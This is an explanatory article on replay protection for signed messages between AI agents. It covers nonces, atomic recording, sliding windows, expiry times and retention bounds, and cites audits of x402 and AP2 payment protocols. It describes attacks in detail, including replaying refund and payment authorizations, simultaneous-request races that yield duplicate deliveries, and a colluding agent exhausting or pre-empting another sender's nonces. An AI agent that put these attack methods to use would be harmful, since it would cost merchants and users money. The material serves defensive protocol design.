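# Replay protection for messages between AI agents: nonces, epochs and expiry times

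## Why a valid signature does not stop a message from being replayed

A replay occurs when someone sends an authentic message again, unchanged, so that the receiver acts on it a second time. AI agents, programs built on language models that call tools and act for their users, are exposed to replays because they now send each other instructions with real effects, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. A receiving agent can check a message's cryptographic signature before acting, which stops forged and altered messages, but an exact copy of a genuine message always passes this check. Receivers therefore also check messages against a record of single-use values called nonces, an epoch number that only increases, and an expiry time.

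Suppose agent A handles customer service for a shop and agent B makes the shop's payments. A signs an instruction to refund $90 on order 17 and sends it to B. B verifies the signature and pays. An hour later, somebody sends B the same bytes. The signature is still valid because the bytes have not changed, so B pays another $90. The customer now has $180, and B's log shows two payments, each backed by a valid signature from A. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) builds a protocol for messages between agents around nearly the same case, a refund of $120 on order 81.

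### What the signature proves

To sign a message, A runs a signing algorithm on the message and a private key that only A holds. Anyone with A's public key can then run a verification algorithm, which takes only the public key, the message and the signature as inputs and returns "accept" or "reject". A message authentication code (MAC) serves a similar purpose but uses one secret key K that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag T = MAC(K, m) and attaches it to the message m. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message that arrived and accepts if the two tags match.

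B can verify A's digital signature without being able to make one. If A and B share a key instead, B can also make valid tags in A's name, so an attacker who takes over B can impersonate A. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) warn of this risk in *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard for signing web requests. The difference hardly matters for replay, so "signature" can refer to both methods here, as it does in the standard.

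Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game. The attacker may ask for valid tags on as many messages as it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and it wins if it produces a valid tag on a message it never asked about. A replay cannot win this game because the sender has already produced the replayed message, so a proof that a MAC is secure in this sense does not cover replay. In *Message Authentication*, Bellare and Rogaway deliberately leave replay out because doing so makes the definition cleaner and lets a designer solve replay separately afterwards. They acknowledge that in practice a replay usually should count as a forgery, as when someone receives $1000 through an authenticated transfer order and then keeps resending the order.

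The verification algorithm's output depends only on the key, the message and the signature. It doesn't take into account the time of day or anything B received earlier. The second copy supplies the same three inputs, so it passes too. A longer key or more elaborate cryptography would not help. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to establish that an agent's request is authorized. To resist replay, that design still relies on records that a gateway keeps outside the proof.

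The receiver needs state, which is information it keeps from one message to the next. But messages get lost, as Bellare and Rogaway point out, and a receiver with state can easily end up in a different state from the one its designers intended.

A valid signature gives B good evidence that A wrote the instruction and that nobody has changed it since. B cannot tell from the signature when A wrote the instruction or whether B has already paid on it. Unless the message names a recipient, B also cannot tell whether A wrote it for B.

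### The adversary

Internet standards usually assume a strong attacker. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) assumes that the two end systems are uncompromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them. According to Ghosh, such an attacker records, replays, reorders, drops and redirects agent messages. It can also delay them, since an attacker who can withhold a message can release it later. B needs protection against an attacker who can do all of this to any message but cannot produce a valid signature in anyone else's name.

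*Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) describes the "Dolev-Yao" attacker long used in the research literature, which can take messages apart and build new ones from pieces and keys it already holds, but cannot break the encryption. This limit separates flaws in a protocol from flaws in a cipher. It suits the study of replay because an attacker can replay a message without breaking the cipher or even reading the message. In an example from Rescorla and Korver, the attacker captures an encrypted order for a stock trade that it cannot decrypt and sends it again, so the trade goes through twice.

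The adversary does not control A. Ghosh considers that harder case, in which malicious text has steered the sending agent or the agent has reported events it hallucinated. An adversary who controlled A would have little need to replay old messages, because it could have A reword the request and sign it again.

### Why an encrypted connection does not settle the matter

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, prevents outsiders from reading what two directly connected programs send each other. An outsider therefore cannot capture a signed message in transit and send it again later. Backman and colleagues call this an important step in preventing replay. But TLS protects each connection separately, and the path from A to B may consist of several connections, with a gateway in the middle that decrypts everything and encrypts it again for the next one.

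Messages also spend time in storage. Rescorla and Korver distinguish channel security, which protects whatever passes through a connection, from object security, which protects the message itself wherever it goes. Their example is e-mail, where TLS protects a message in transit but not in the recipient's mailbox or in the intermediate files where servers queue it. Messages that agents send through queues and inboxes are exposed in much the same way.

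*Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a group of language-model agents against governance requirements for clinical use. The agents exchange messages through a relay that keeps mailboxes. The tests exposed gaps, and the hardened relay had to add two rules that bear on replay. It refuses any request whose timestamp falls outside a 30-second window or whose nonce it has already seen within that window, and it lets only the authenticated owner of a mailbox read it. Without the second rule, other agents could copy authentic messages from the mailbox and replay them. All the changes to the relay came to about 80 lines of Python.

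Encryption helps least when the replayer is a party to the exchange, like the payee who replays the order in the $1000 example. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, study agents that pass a task along a chain, each doing part of the work and delegating the rest. In their protocol, every agent appends its own signed message to all the earlier ones and forwards the whole bundle, so that an auditor can later work out who did what. An agent far down the chain therefore legitimately holds signed copies of every earlier step. The attacker in this study cannot see messages between other agents, so it is weaker than the one who controls the network. It can still resend a valid message to make an honest agent repeat work, and Laws and colleagues note that signature and hash checks alone cannot detect this.

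In October 2025, Christopher Patton and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying the signature to the connection for automated web clients, because they were concerned that a signed request might not be enough by itself. Their draft, which Patton announced in a message that Rundgren quotes on a public mailing list, adds a signed component that binds the request to its TLS channel. A copy sent over any other connection should then fail. This suits direct requests, but an original message sent through a queue would also fail, because B's connection is to the queue and not to A. The method therefore does little for agents that leave messages for one another.

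### Four properties that "freshness" runs together

What B needs beyond proof of authorship comes apart into four properties. Each can fail while the signature stays valid.

| Property | What it requires | A failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | B accepts a given message no more than once | The refund arrives twice and the customer gets $180 |
| Recency | A made the message recently enough for B to act on it | The refund arrives for the first time three weeks late |
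| Order | B acts on A's messages in the sequence in which A made them | A sets the refund limit to $500, then to $50, and the two messages arrive the other way round |
| Correct recipient | The receiver is the one A named | A copy goes to C, the shop's second payment agent |

People often use "freshness" to cover uniqueness, correct recipient and recency, which hides the differences between them. Ghosh's goal of "freshness of delivery" means acting on each message at most once, and only if the message names the receiver. This definition does not require the message to be recent; the protocol limits age by a separate rule.

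Having one of the four properties seldom ensures another. A copy that reaches B one second after the original is recent, but B still pays twice. A message that B has never accepted before can still be old. Uniqueness also applies to each receiver separately, so if B and C each accept the refund once, neither has accepted a repeat, but the shop loses $180. The one exception is strict order, which ensures uniqueness. If B requires every message from A to carry a higher sequence number than the last, it rejects a second copy. Strict order does not ensure recency, because the next message in the sequence can be a month old.

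Replaying an old message can do worse damage than duplicating a payment. Pucella describes a protocol in which a trusted server sends two parties a new key for each conversation. An attacker records one of these exchanges and spends months obtaining its key, perhaps by breaking into one party's computer. When the two parties next request a key, the attacker intercepts the request and sends back the server's old reply. Because the reply is authentic, both parties adopt a key that the attacker knows, and the attacker can read the whole conversation.

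Designers most easily overlook message order, because some instructions look safe to repeat. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends instructions of the form "set position to X" over "increase by X" because repeating the former does limited damage. That advice is sound as long as no newer instruction has taken effect before the repeat. If A has since set the position to Y, replaying the old "set position to X" undoes the newer decision.

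### Replay and delayed delivery

Delayed delivery means withholding an authentic message and delivering it for the first time later than the sender intended. For example, A signs the refund on Monday and the adversary holds it back. On Tuesday the shop settles the complaint by sending a replacement. On Thursday the adversary lets the message through, and B, which has not received it before, pays $90 that the shop no longer owes.

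Nothing arrived twice, so this is not a replay in the strict sense, although usage varies. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* counts both reuse of a nonce and "deferred presentation outside the validity window" as replay. Separate names are useful because B needs different evidence to detect each. B can detect a repeat from its own records, but a late first delivery has no earlier copy to find, so B has to rely on something in the message, such as a time it can compare with a clock.

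The adversary can also cause a double payment by delaying a message. It withholds A's first refund instruction. When A gets no reply, it signs a second instruction for the same refund, and B pays. The adversary then releases the first instruction and B pays again, because it has received two different messages, each only once.

### The message format

For B to check any of this, the relevant facts have to be inside the signed message. A message m has seven fields, and A signs all of them together:

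m = (s, r, e, n, t, x, c), with signature σ = Sign(A's private key, m).

| Symbol | Field | Value in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Sender | A |
| r | Recipient | B |
| e | Epoch, a number that only ever rises | 4 |
| n | Nonce, a value that A uses in one message only | 8c1f07d2 |
| t | Issue time, when A made the message | 09:00:00 |
| x | Expiry time, after which B must refuse it | 09:05:00 |
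| c | Content | Refund $90 on order 17 |

The epoch has nothing to do with the Unix epoch, the moment in 1970 from which many computers count seconds.

Two published formats for agents share some fields with this one, but neither has a field for an epoch. The envelope in Ghosh has a sender, a recipient, a timestamp and a nonce. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorizes what agents do, computes a MAC over a user identifier, a session identifier, a hash of the content, a nonce and a timestamp.

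The signature must cover all seven fields. If A left the expiry time x unsigned, the adversary could replace it with a later one and the signature would still verify. Backman and colleagues describe the extreme case, a signature that covers no part of the message, which an attacker could attach to any message. Their standard does not cover the body of a web message directly. The sender has to sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the body, and the receiver has to compare that digest with the body that arrived. If the receiver skips this check, an attacker can swap the body and leave the digest unchanged.

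B first verifies σ and confirms that r names B. It then checks whether it has already accepted a message from A with the nonce n, whether the epoch e is lower than the highest epoch it has accepted from A, and whether the expiry time x has passed.

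## Per-sender nonces: recognising a message already accepted

B can recognise a repeat by storing only the nonces of messages, not the whole messages. For each sender s, its nonce memory holds the set Seen[s] of nonces it has accepted from s. When a message from s arrives with nonce n, B refuses it if Seen[s] already contains n. Otherwise, B adds n to Seen[s] and then acts. When the first copy of the refund arrives, B therefore adds 8c1f07d2 to Seen[A]. When the second copy arrives an hour later, B finds the nonce there and does not pay.

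The adversary cannot give the old refund a new nonce, because A's signature covers every field, including the nonce. The zero-knowledge proofs in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* also cover the nonce, to prevent the same change.

### Checking and recording in one step

B has to look up the nonce and record it in one atomic step, so that nothing else can read or change the memory in between. Otherwise, if B runs more than one worker and the adversary sends two copies of the refund at the same moment, two workers could each find the nonce unrecorded and accept their copy.

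| Step | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Seen[A] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up 8c1f07d2 and does not find it | | Empty |
| 2 | | Looks up 8c1f07d2 and does not find it | Empty |
| 3 | Records the nonce and pays $90 | | 8c1f07d2 |
| 4 | | Records the nonce and pays $90 | 8c1f07d2 |

Each worker checked before paying, and the customer still has $180.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced this race on a live payment system, x402. This protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase lets an agent pay for a web resource by attaching a signed, single-use payment authorization to its request. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and the payer's balance within milliseconds, and the merchant can then deliver immediately. The blockchain marks the nonce as used only later, when the payment settles. Ling and colleagues set up their own merchant and,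 in each of 50 rounds, sent it 20 simultaneous requests with the same authorization. In three of the 50 rounds, the merchant delivered twice but received one payment. The blockchain's nonce check worked, so its records show no duplicate.

An operation called set-if-absent closes the gap. It writes the nonce only if the store does not already contain it, and returns whether it wrote anything. The store handles these requests one at a time, so only one worker can succeed, and only that worker pays. *aiAuthZ*, which authenticates the messages that users send to their agents, uses this operation. Its gateway checks the timestamp and the MAC, then performs a set-if-absent on the nonce in Redis, a fast database that several processes can share. The evidence that this works is thin. The project's unit tests cover nonce verification, but its published experiments are about which tools an agent may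 call, and none of them replays a message.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation in a verifier for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Under AP2, an agent pays by presenting a mandate, a signed permission to make a particular payment. In the paper's simulations, a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. Adding the nonce check stopped replays in the original context but missed mandates that the attacker had redirected to another task or merchant. The verifier stopped those too once it compared each request with a hash of the intended task, agent, merchant and scope. These perfect scores are expected, since each check directly tests for the attack it stopped.

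Ling and colleagues propose adding a "pending" state for x402 nonces, between "unused" and "used". The first request to claim a nonce makes it pending, and it becomes used once the payment settles. Any other request with that nonce fails immediately, however long settlement takes.

All processes that accept messages for B must share one record of accepted nonces. If several aiAuthZ gateways each kept their own, a message already accepted by one gateway could be replayed to another. Ghosh's reference implementation keeps a separate record in each process, so the operator has to route all of one sender's messages to the same process.

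B records the nonce before acting because it may crash between the two steps. If it pays first and crashes before recording the nonce, a replay will trigger a second payment. If it records the nonce first and crashes before paying, nobody gets paid, and B will refuse even an honest resend of the same message. A then has to find out what happened and perhaps sign a new instruction, which is a nuisance but is better for the shop than paying twice. Recording first gives uniqueness, also called at-most-once acceptance, but does not guarantee that B carries out the message.

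### Random nonces

A can draw its nonces at random or count upwards, as long as it never uses the same value twice. Guessing the next nonce doesn't help the adversary, because the adversary cannot sign a message that uses it.

Random values can repeat by chance. B then mistakes a new, honest message for a replay and refuses it. If B remembers M nonces from A, and each nonce consists of b random bits, the probability of this for any new message is

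M / 2^b.

Ghosh's receiver stores up to 4,096 nonces per sender by default. The nonce in the refund example, 8c1f07d2, has 32 bits. Once the receiver has stored 4,096 nonces, the probability that a new random nonce matches one of them is 4,096 / 2^32 = 2^−20, so it wrongly refuses about one new message in a million. With 128-bit nonces, the probability falls to 2^−116, which is negligible.

Short nonces are more likely to clash when the receiver keeps every nonce it has accepted, as a blockchain contract may. *ERC-8248*, a proposal for payment authorizations on Ethereum-type blockchains, includes figures from 60 days of real traffic in which one payer issued 81,731 authorizations to a single payee. With random 32-bit nonces, the chance of at least one clash would have been 54%, because that many nonces form about 3.3 billion pairs and each pair has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. Actual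 designs use longer nonces. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a method for verifying the output of commercial language-model services, requires clients to use at least 128 bits. Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, the transfer standard behind many x402 payments, uses 256.

### Counters and the sliding window

With a counter, A numbers its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the simplest version, B stores only the highest number it has accepted, instead of thousands of nonces, and refuses any message whose number is not higher. But if message 7 arrives before message 6, B accepts 7 and then refuses 6, even though it has never seen 6 before.

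IPsec, a family of standards for protecting individual network packets, deals with this by means of a sliding window. Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, requires receivers to support a window of at least 32 sequence numbers and recommends 64 as the default. Zhang and Tsou (2012), in *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting*, write the window as a range [WB, WT]. WT is the highest number accepted so far, W is the size of the window, and WB = WT − W + 1. For every number in the range the receiver keeps one bit, which is 1 if that packet has arrived and 0 if it has not. When a packet with number S arrives, the receiver proceeds as follows:

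- If S is below WB, it refuses the packet.
- If S lies inside the window, it looks at bit S − WB. A 1 means that the packet is a repeat. If the bit is 0, the receiver accepts the packet and sets the bit to 1.
- If S is above WT, it accepts the packet, moves the window up until S is at the top, and marks the numbers it skipped as not yet seen.

All of this assumes that the packet also passes its integrity check. Here is a small window of eight numbers, which starts at 13–20 with 16 and 19 still missing:

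| Number that arrives | What the receiver finds | Result | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Inside the window, bit is 0 | Accept, set the bit to 1 | 13–20 |
| 19 again | Inside the window, bit is 1 | Refuse | 13–20 |
| 23 | Above the window | Accept, mark 21 and 22 as not seen | 16–23 |
| 25 | Above the window | Accept, mark 24 as not seen | 18–25 |
| 16 | Below the window | Refuse | 18–25 |

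The receiver refuses 16 even though it never accepted it. Because it no longer has a bit for 16, it cannot distinguish a late original from a replay, so refusing is the only safe choice. A wider window loses fewer late packets, and each extra number takes one bit. Sixty-four numbers fit into 8 bytes, whereas 64 random 128-bit nonces take 1,024 bytes.

Wide windows slow down a simple implementation, because it shifts the whole string of bits each time the window moves. Zhang and Tsou avoid the shifting by arranging the bits in a ring of blocks. Their example has 32 blocks of 32 bits. The lowest five binary digits of S select a bit within a block, and the next five select the block. Number 1,000 maps to bit 8 of block 31, and so does number 2,024, one full turn of the ring later. Whenever the top of the window enters a new block, the receiver sets that block to zero to clear the entries from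 the previous turn. One block has to stay in reserve, so a ring of 1,024 bits provides a window of 992. Zhang and Tsou took the idea from the software for a processor with about a dozen encryption cores. The cores take varying amounts of time to process packets, which can put the packets so far out of order that a window of 64 or 128 is too small.

A bitmap needs the same atomic step as a list of nonces. When the FreeBSD operating system adopted the ring method, the developer fabient noted in *IPsec RFC6479 support for replay window sizes* that the earlier code did not lock the window and might have let replays through.

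### Gaps and parallel workers

Counters save the receiver memory but make more work for the sender. A has to save its count across restarts, because if it starts again from 1, B will refuse its messages until the count passes the old window. Workers that send in A's name also have to share the counter, since two workers that both read 41 will both send 42, and B will refuse one of the messages.

Giving each worker its own range of numbers does not help if B keeps a single window for all of them. If worker 1 takes numbers 1 to 1,000 and worker 2 starts at 1,001, the first message from worker 2 moves the window up to 1,001, and B then refuses nearly everything worker 1 sends. Kent's standard provides no replay protection for several senders that share one sequence, and recommends turning the check off in that case unless the parties have arranged their own mechanism.

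Agents that use blockchain accounts face a stricter counter still. Each Ethereum account records how many of its transactions have executed. As *Permuting Transactions in Ethereum Blocks* (2025) explains, a transaction is valid only if its nonce equals that number when it executes, so there is no window of acceptable nonces. If an agent signs transactions 5, 6 and 7 and number 5 is lost, 6 and 7 cannot execute until a transaction numbered 5 does. If the agent and its human operator use the account at the same time, they may both sign a transaction numbered 5, and only one of the two can execute. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* attributes such collisions to ordinary concurrent use rather than an attack, and recommends having one component assign all the nonces.

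ERC-3009 avoids these problems by using random nonces, so a payer can sign many authorizations at once without worrying about their order. But random nonces take more storage. By ERC-8248's count, the 81,731 authorizations mentioned above need 81,731 storage slots with random nonces, 320 with a bitmap, and one with ERC-8248's own "keyed" counters. A keyed nonce has two parts, a key that identifies a sequence and a number that counts within it. In the forum discussion of *ERC-3009*, a commenter points out that keyed counters also allow parallel payments, since each worker can have its own sequence. Within a sequence, however, one lost message still holds up all the later ones.

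Counters can also leak information. FlashProve-Next does not let its server number requests with a counter that clients can see, because a client could work out from the gaps how many requests other customers had made.

For most agents that send each other messages, random 128-bit nonces are probably a better choice than counters. Any worker can generate one without coordinating with the others, and an ordinary server can easily store 16 bytes per message. Counters make sense where storage is expensive, as on a blockchain, or where a single process sends everything. A strict counter also keeps messages in order, which random nonces cannot do.

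### A separate memory for each sender

If senders use counters, B needs a separate memory for each sender. A and C both start at 1, so with a shared memory B would refuse C's first message because A had already used that number. Long random nonces prevent such accidents, but a hostile sender could still exploit a shared memory in two ways.

Suppose agent D may send messages to B, and D is working with the adversary on the network. The adversary intercepts A's refund, reads the nonce 8c1f07d2 and holds the message back. D then signs a harmless message of its own with that nonce. B records it, and when the refund finally arrives, B refuses it as a repeat. D can also help a replay to succeed. If the common memory has room for 4,096 nonces and B discards the oldest when it is full, D sends 4,096 valid messages. These push out A's nonce, and a replay of the refund goes through. With a separate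 memory for each sender, D can use up or push out only its own nonces. (A busy sender can still fill its own memory, which calls for a further rule.)

The AP2 verifier has the first of these weaknesses, at least as Lan and colleagues describe its algorithm. It stores each nonce without the sender's name, so anyone who could obtain a valid mandate with a nonce they chose could block another customer's payment. Lan and colleagues' attack tests do not cover this case. By contrast, the token contract behind x402 records nonces separately for each payer.

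In Ghosh's protocol, a sender is defined as the combination of signing key and agent name, and s in Seen[s] has the same meaning here. The agents hold no keys. A signing service signs for many agents and identifies each by a name such as uid:990101, and another signing service may have an unrelated agent with the same name. If B identified senders by name alone, these two agents would share a memory and could use up each other's nonces, while using the key alone would make all the agents of one signing service share a memory. When A changes to a new key, B starts a new, empty memory for it, but must keep the old one while it still accepts messages signed with the old key.

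### Which messages use up a nonce

B should verify the signature before it records anything. Otherwise an outsider could send B a forged message that names A as the sender and contains a nonce copied from a genuine message in transit. B would record the nonce, reject the forgery for its bad signature, and later refuse the genuine message. The damage would be worse with a sliding window, because a single forged message with an enormous sequence number would move the window so far ahead that B would refuse all of A's real messages.

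B can safely look up the nonce before verifying the message, as long as the lookup changes nothing. Kent allows receivers to check the sequence number first and drop obvious duplicates before doing any cryptography, but they may update the window only after the integrity check succeeds. The early lookup can save a good deal of work. In Lan and colleagues' simulation, verifying a signature took about 2.5 of the total 3.7 milliseconds, while the nonce operation took about 1.0. A message that passes the early lookup must still go through the atomic check afterwards, because another worker may have accepted a copy in the meantime.

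Some messages with valid signatures should also leave the memory unchanged. Ghosh's receiver does not record the nonce of a message addressed to someone else. It also does not record the nonce if it lacks the schema, the document that defines the request's format, since the same message may succeed once the receiver has obtained it. The receiver does record the nonce if a message fails because its sender lacks the necessary permission, since Ghosh reasons that the message would only fail again. Where the rules can change, recording the nonce also prevents a refused request from succeeding later. Suppose B refuses a $400 refund because the limit is $100, and the shop later raises the limit to $500. If B had not recorded the nonce, anyone with a copy of the old request could now get it paid.

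The opposite mistake is to act on a message without using up its nonce. Ling and colleagues found an example in the official x402 adapter for Flask, a Python web framework. The adapter settles a payment only if the merchant's response has a status code in the 200s, which signals success. Many sites deliver files through a redirect, which has the code 302. The customer then gets the file, but the adapter never settles the payment and the authorization remains unused. The other eight adapters in the study do not have this fault.

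### How far back the check reaches

The check can catch only those repeats whose nonces B still stores. Once B deletes 8c1f07d2, it would treat a repeat of the refund message as new. The amount of memory needed to keep nonces longer therefore matters, and Lan and colleagues tried to measure it. They sent their verifier 10,000 requests a second for 10 seconds, keeping each nonce for 5, 30, 60 or 300 seconds. Memory use grew with the retention time at first, then levelled off at about 12 MB. They concluded that storage depends on "peak concurrency" (the load at the busiest moment), not on the total number of transactions handled.

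The levelling off has a simpler explanation. A run of 10 seconds at 10,000 requests a second produces 100,000 nonces in total. With any retention time above 10 seconds, the test ended before the verifier had deleted a single one, so 30, 60 and 300 seconds were bound to give the same result. To find the memory needed under a steady load, multiply the rate by the retention time:

10,000 per second × 300 seconds = 3,000,000 nonces.

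The measured 12 MB for 100,000 nonces comes to about 120 bytes each, so 3 million would take roughly 360 MB, thirty times the reported peak. The paper's estimate of "several megabytes" for a sustained load with 60 seconds of retention is also too low, because the 600,000 nonces retained would take about 72 MB.

Lan and colleagues are still right that memory use stops growing under a steady load, and a server can easily hold 360 MB. But memory use levels off only because the verifier deletes old nonces. Keeping them all would add about 100 GB a day at that rate. A small shop that receives 10,000 messages a day could keep every nonce and use less than half a gigabyte a year. A busier receiver has to delete nonces, and it can safely delete one only when some other check would refuse a replay of the message that carried it.

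## Expiry times: limiting how long a message can be used

An expiry time lets B refuse an old message without remembering it. The refund on order 17 has the signed expiry time x = 09:05:00, so B refuses a copy that arrives at noon even if B has deleted the nonce 8c1f07d2.

A sets x by A's clock and B checks it against B's, but the two clocks rarely agree to the second. B therefore allows for a difference of up to δ, the clock tolerance. If δ is 30 seconds, B accepts the refund until B's clock passes 09:05:30.

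### The sender's expiry and the receiver's age limit

A chooses the expiry time x because A knows how long the instruction stays useful. An order to buy at today's price is out of date within minutes, while a refund can wait until tomorrow. But if A could choose any expiry time, it could choose one in 2126, and B would have to guard against copies for a century. B can therefore cap the lifetime by refusing any message whose x is more than L after its issue time t. B can also set its own age limit and refuse any message whose t is more than, say, five minutes in the past, whatever x is.

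An example in Ratify's *Challenges & freshness* shows why a receiver might want an age limit as well as the sender's expiry. In Ratify, an agent proves its authority with a bundle containing a certificate, which may last seven days, and a signed time. Eve records a bundle at 09:00 on day 1 and replays it at 09:00 on day 8. The certificate has not quite expired, so a receiver that checks only expiry accepts the bundle. A receiver that also checks the signed time sees that it is seven days old and rejects the bundle. An age check alone would not stop Eve from replaying the bundle a few seconds after recording it, although Ratify's documentation presents the check as defeating replay.

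### What expiry stops and what it permits

Expiry times block delayed messages as well as replays of old ones. If messages had expired after five minutes, B would have refused the refund message that the adversary held back from Monday to Thursday.

A can also use the expiry time to work out when it can safely try again. Suppose A gets no reply about the refund. B's clock may run 30 seconds behind A's, and B allows another 30 seconds of tolerance, so once A's clock has passed 09:06:00, B can no longer accept the message. A still has to find out whether B paid before then, since B's reply may have been lost. If B did not pay, A can sign a new refund without risking a second payment if the adversary releases the old message later.

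However, an expiry time does not stop an adversary from repeating a message before the deadline. If B checks only the signature and the expiry time, the adversary can send the refund once a second from 09:00:00 to 09:05:30. B then pays about 330 times, nearly $30,000 in all.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, audited three software kits for x402 payments and found this weakness. All three kits refused payments outside their time window, but none kept a record of the payments it had already honoured. When the researchers sent 5, 10 or 50 copies of one payment at once, a Python kit delivered the paid resource once for every copy. A Rust kit did the same in its "optimistic" mode, which responds before the payment settles. In its slower mode, the Rust kit waited for settlement and delivered only once, because the blockchain refused to accept the same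 nonce again.

They also sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of a payment to a live service on a test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment of $0.001. On their own test server, duplicates disappeared once the server recorded each payment's identifier.

### A token with an expiry time and no nonce

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) token that relies on an expiry time and does not require receivers to remember used nonces. The token records who authorized a task, what they asked for and in which session. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. The token expires after 24 hours by default. A receiver checks the protocol version, the expiry time, the main signature, the entries' numbering, signatures and count, and the session identifier.

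None of these seven checks uses a record of earlier tokens, so a receiver that keeps no other state cannot recognise a repeat. Dalugoda sees an advantage in needing only a public key, the session identifier and the current time for verification. The last check, session binding, stops a thief from using the token in another session, but the thief can present it any number of times in the original session until it expires. Dalugoda acknowledges that a stolen token stays useful there and advises lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work. Cutting the lifetime from 24 hours to five minutes makes the period of risk 288 times shorter, though a thief can still send many copies in that time.

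Every HDP token has a unique identifier, which Helixar Labs, the company behind HDP, describes as a way to detect duplicates. But a receiver could not simply refuse every identifier it had seen before. An agent that calls the same service three times during one task would probably present the same token each time, and a service following that rule would refuse the second and third calls.

The design has since changed. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (Dalugoda, 2026), the August draft standard, still had the expiry and session checks and recommended at least 128 random bits for the session identifier. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), the October 6 draft, removes both checks and the rest of the replay defence. HDP is now only a record for auditors, and a service must not use it to decide whether to act. Its expiry time only marks the end of the period for which the person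 authorized the task. Dalugoda credits the change to a reviewer, Alan Karp, who warned that relying on the token before an action would create a second access control system beside the real one. Anyone who adopts HDP has to get replay protection from whatever system authorizes the request.

### How long B must keep a nonce

In a June mailing-list post, *How long do you have to remember a nonce?*, Karp (2026) observed that specifications for AI agents often use nonces, which a receiver apparently has to remember for ever unless something expires. Mark Miller replied that a counter would avoid this storage problem. Raoul Duke suggested storing each nonce until an expiry date and then forgetting it. Karp agreed, and added that the date could equally belong to whatever the nonce protects.

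Clock tolerance complicates this rule. Suppose B accepts a message only if it passes three tests, where "now" is the reading of B's clock:

1. The issue time is not too far ahead: t ≤ now + δ.
2. The message has not expired: now ≤ x + δ.
3. The lifetime is not too long: x − t ≤ L.

A copy can pass the second test until B's clock reads x + δ, so B must keep the nonce until then. To find the longest time this can take, let a be the time at which B accepts the message. The third test gives x ≤ t + L, and the first gives t ≤ a + δ. Therefore

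x + δ ≤ t + L + δ ≤ a + L + 2δ.

B never has to keep a nonce for longer than L + 2δ after accepting it. With L = 300 seconds and δ = 30 seconds, the retention time is 360 seconds. One δ is there because A's clock may run ahead, and the other because B goes on accepting the message for a while after it expires. In the worst case, A's clock is 30 seconds fast:

| B's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
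| 09:00:00 | B accepts a message with t = 09:00:30 and x = 09:05:30 |
| 09:05:00 | The nonce is 300 seconds old, but a copy would still pass all three time tests |
| 09:06:00 | Last moment at which a copy passes |
| After 09:06:00 | B refuses every copy as expired and can delete the nonce |

A programmer might well keep nonces for exactly 300 seconds, the lifetime of a message. The adversary could then replay this message between 09:05:00 and 09:06:00.

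B can either keep every nonce for 360 seconds or store each one with its own deletion time, x + δ. For the original refund, which has t = 09:00:00, the deletion time is 09:05:30. B should add a small margin for its own delays, because a worker might check the time just before the deadline and look up the nonce two seconds later, after another process has deleted it.

The first test prevents a message dated in the future from staying usable long after it is sent. Without this test, A could date a message a year ahead and give it a lifetime of five minutes. The message and its copies would then pass the other two tests at any time in the coming year.

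### Checking the INK rule

Some receivers check only the issue time t, and accept a message if t is at most P seconds in the past and at most F seconds in the future. A message stays acceptable longest if it arrives when t is F seconds ahead of the receiver's clock. The receiver accepts it until t is P seconds old, so the retention time is P + F. Setting P = L + δ and F = δ gives L + 2δ, which matches the earlier formula.

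INK is a draft protocol that agents use to arrange meetings and introductions for people. INK Protocol's *Replay Protection* requires a receiver to reject messages with timestamps more than 5 minutes old or more than 30 seconds ahead, and to remember nonces for 10 minutes. A message timestamped 30 seconds ahead can be accepted for up to 330 seconds after it first arrives, so 10 minutes is long enough, with 270 seconds to spare.

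The number is sound, but INK gives the wrong reason for it. The memory has to exceed five minutes because receivers accept timestamps up to 30 seconds in the future. INK says the longer memory prevents an old message from returning with a fresh timestamp after the receiver has forgotten its nonce. But the signature covers the timestamp, so only the original sender could make such a message, and the sender could just as easily choose a new nonce.

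INK Protocol's overview requires receivers to reject duplicate nonces only "within the 5-minute window". An implementer who reads this as five minutes of memory could build a receiver that accepts a message at 09:00:00 with a timestamp of 09:00:30, forgets its nonce at 09:05:00, and accepts a replay until 09:05:30.

### The replay theorem for x402

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about when an x402 server resists replay. They call the time for which the server remembers a payment its "TTL". Since that term usually means the lifetime of a message, K stands for the server's memory here. The theorem has five premises:

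- The server claims each combination of payment and resource in one atomic step before it delivers anything.
- It keeps that claim for K seconds.
- It refuses a payment whose timestamp differs from its own clock by more than W seconds in either direction.
- K is greater than W.
- The attacker may control the network and any number of payers. The server is honest.

Under these conditions, the probability of a successful replay within K seconds of the first acceptance is zero. Without the claim, an attacker can send a payment n times and receive n deliveries, which is the converse part of the theorem. The experiments with the Python kit confirmed this.

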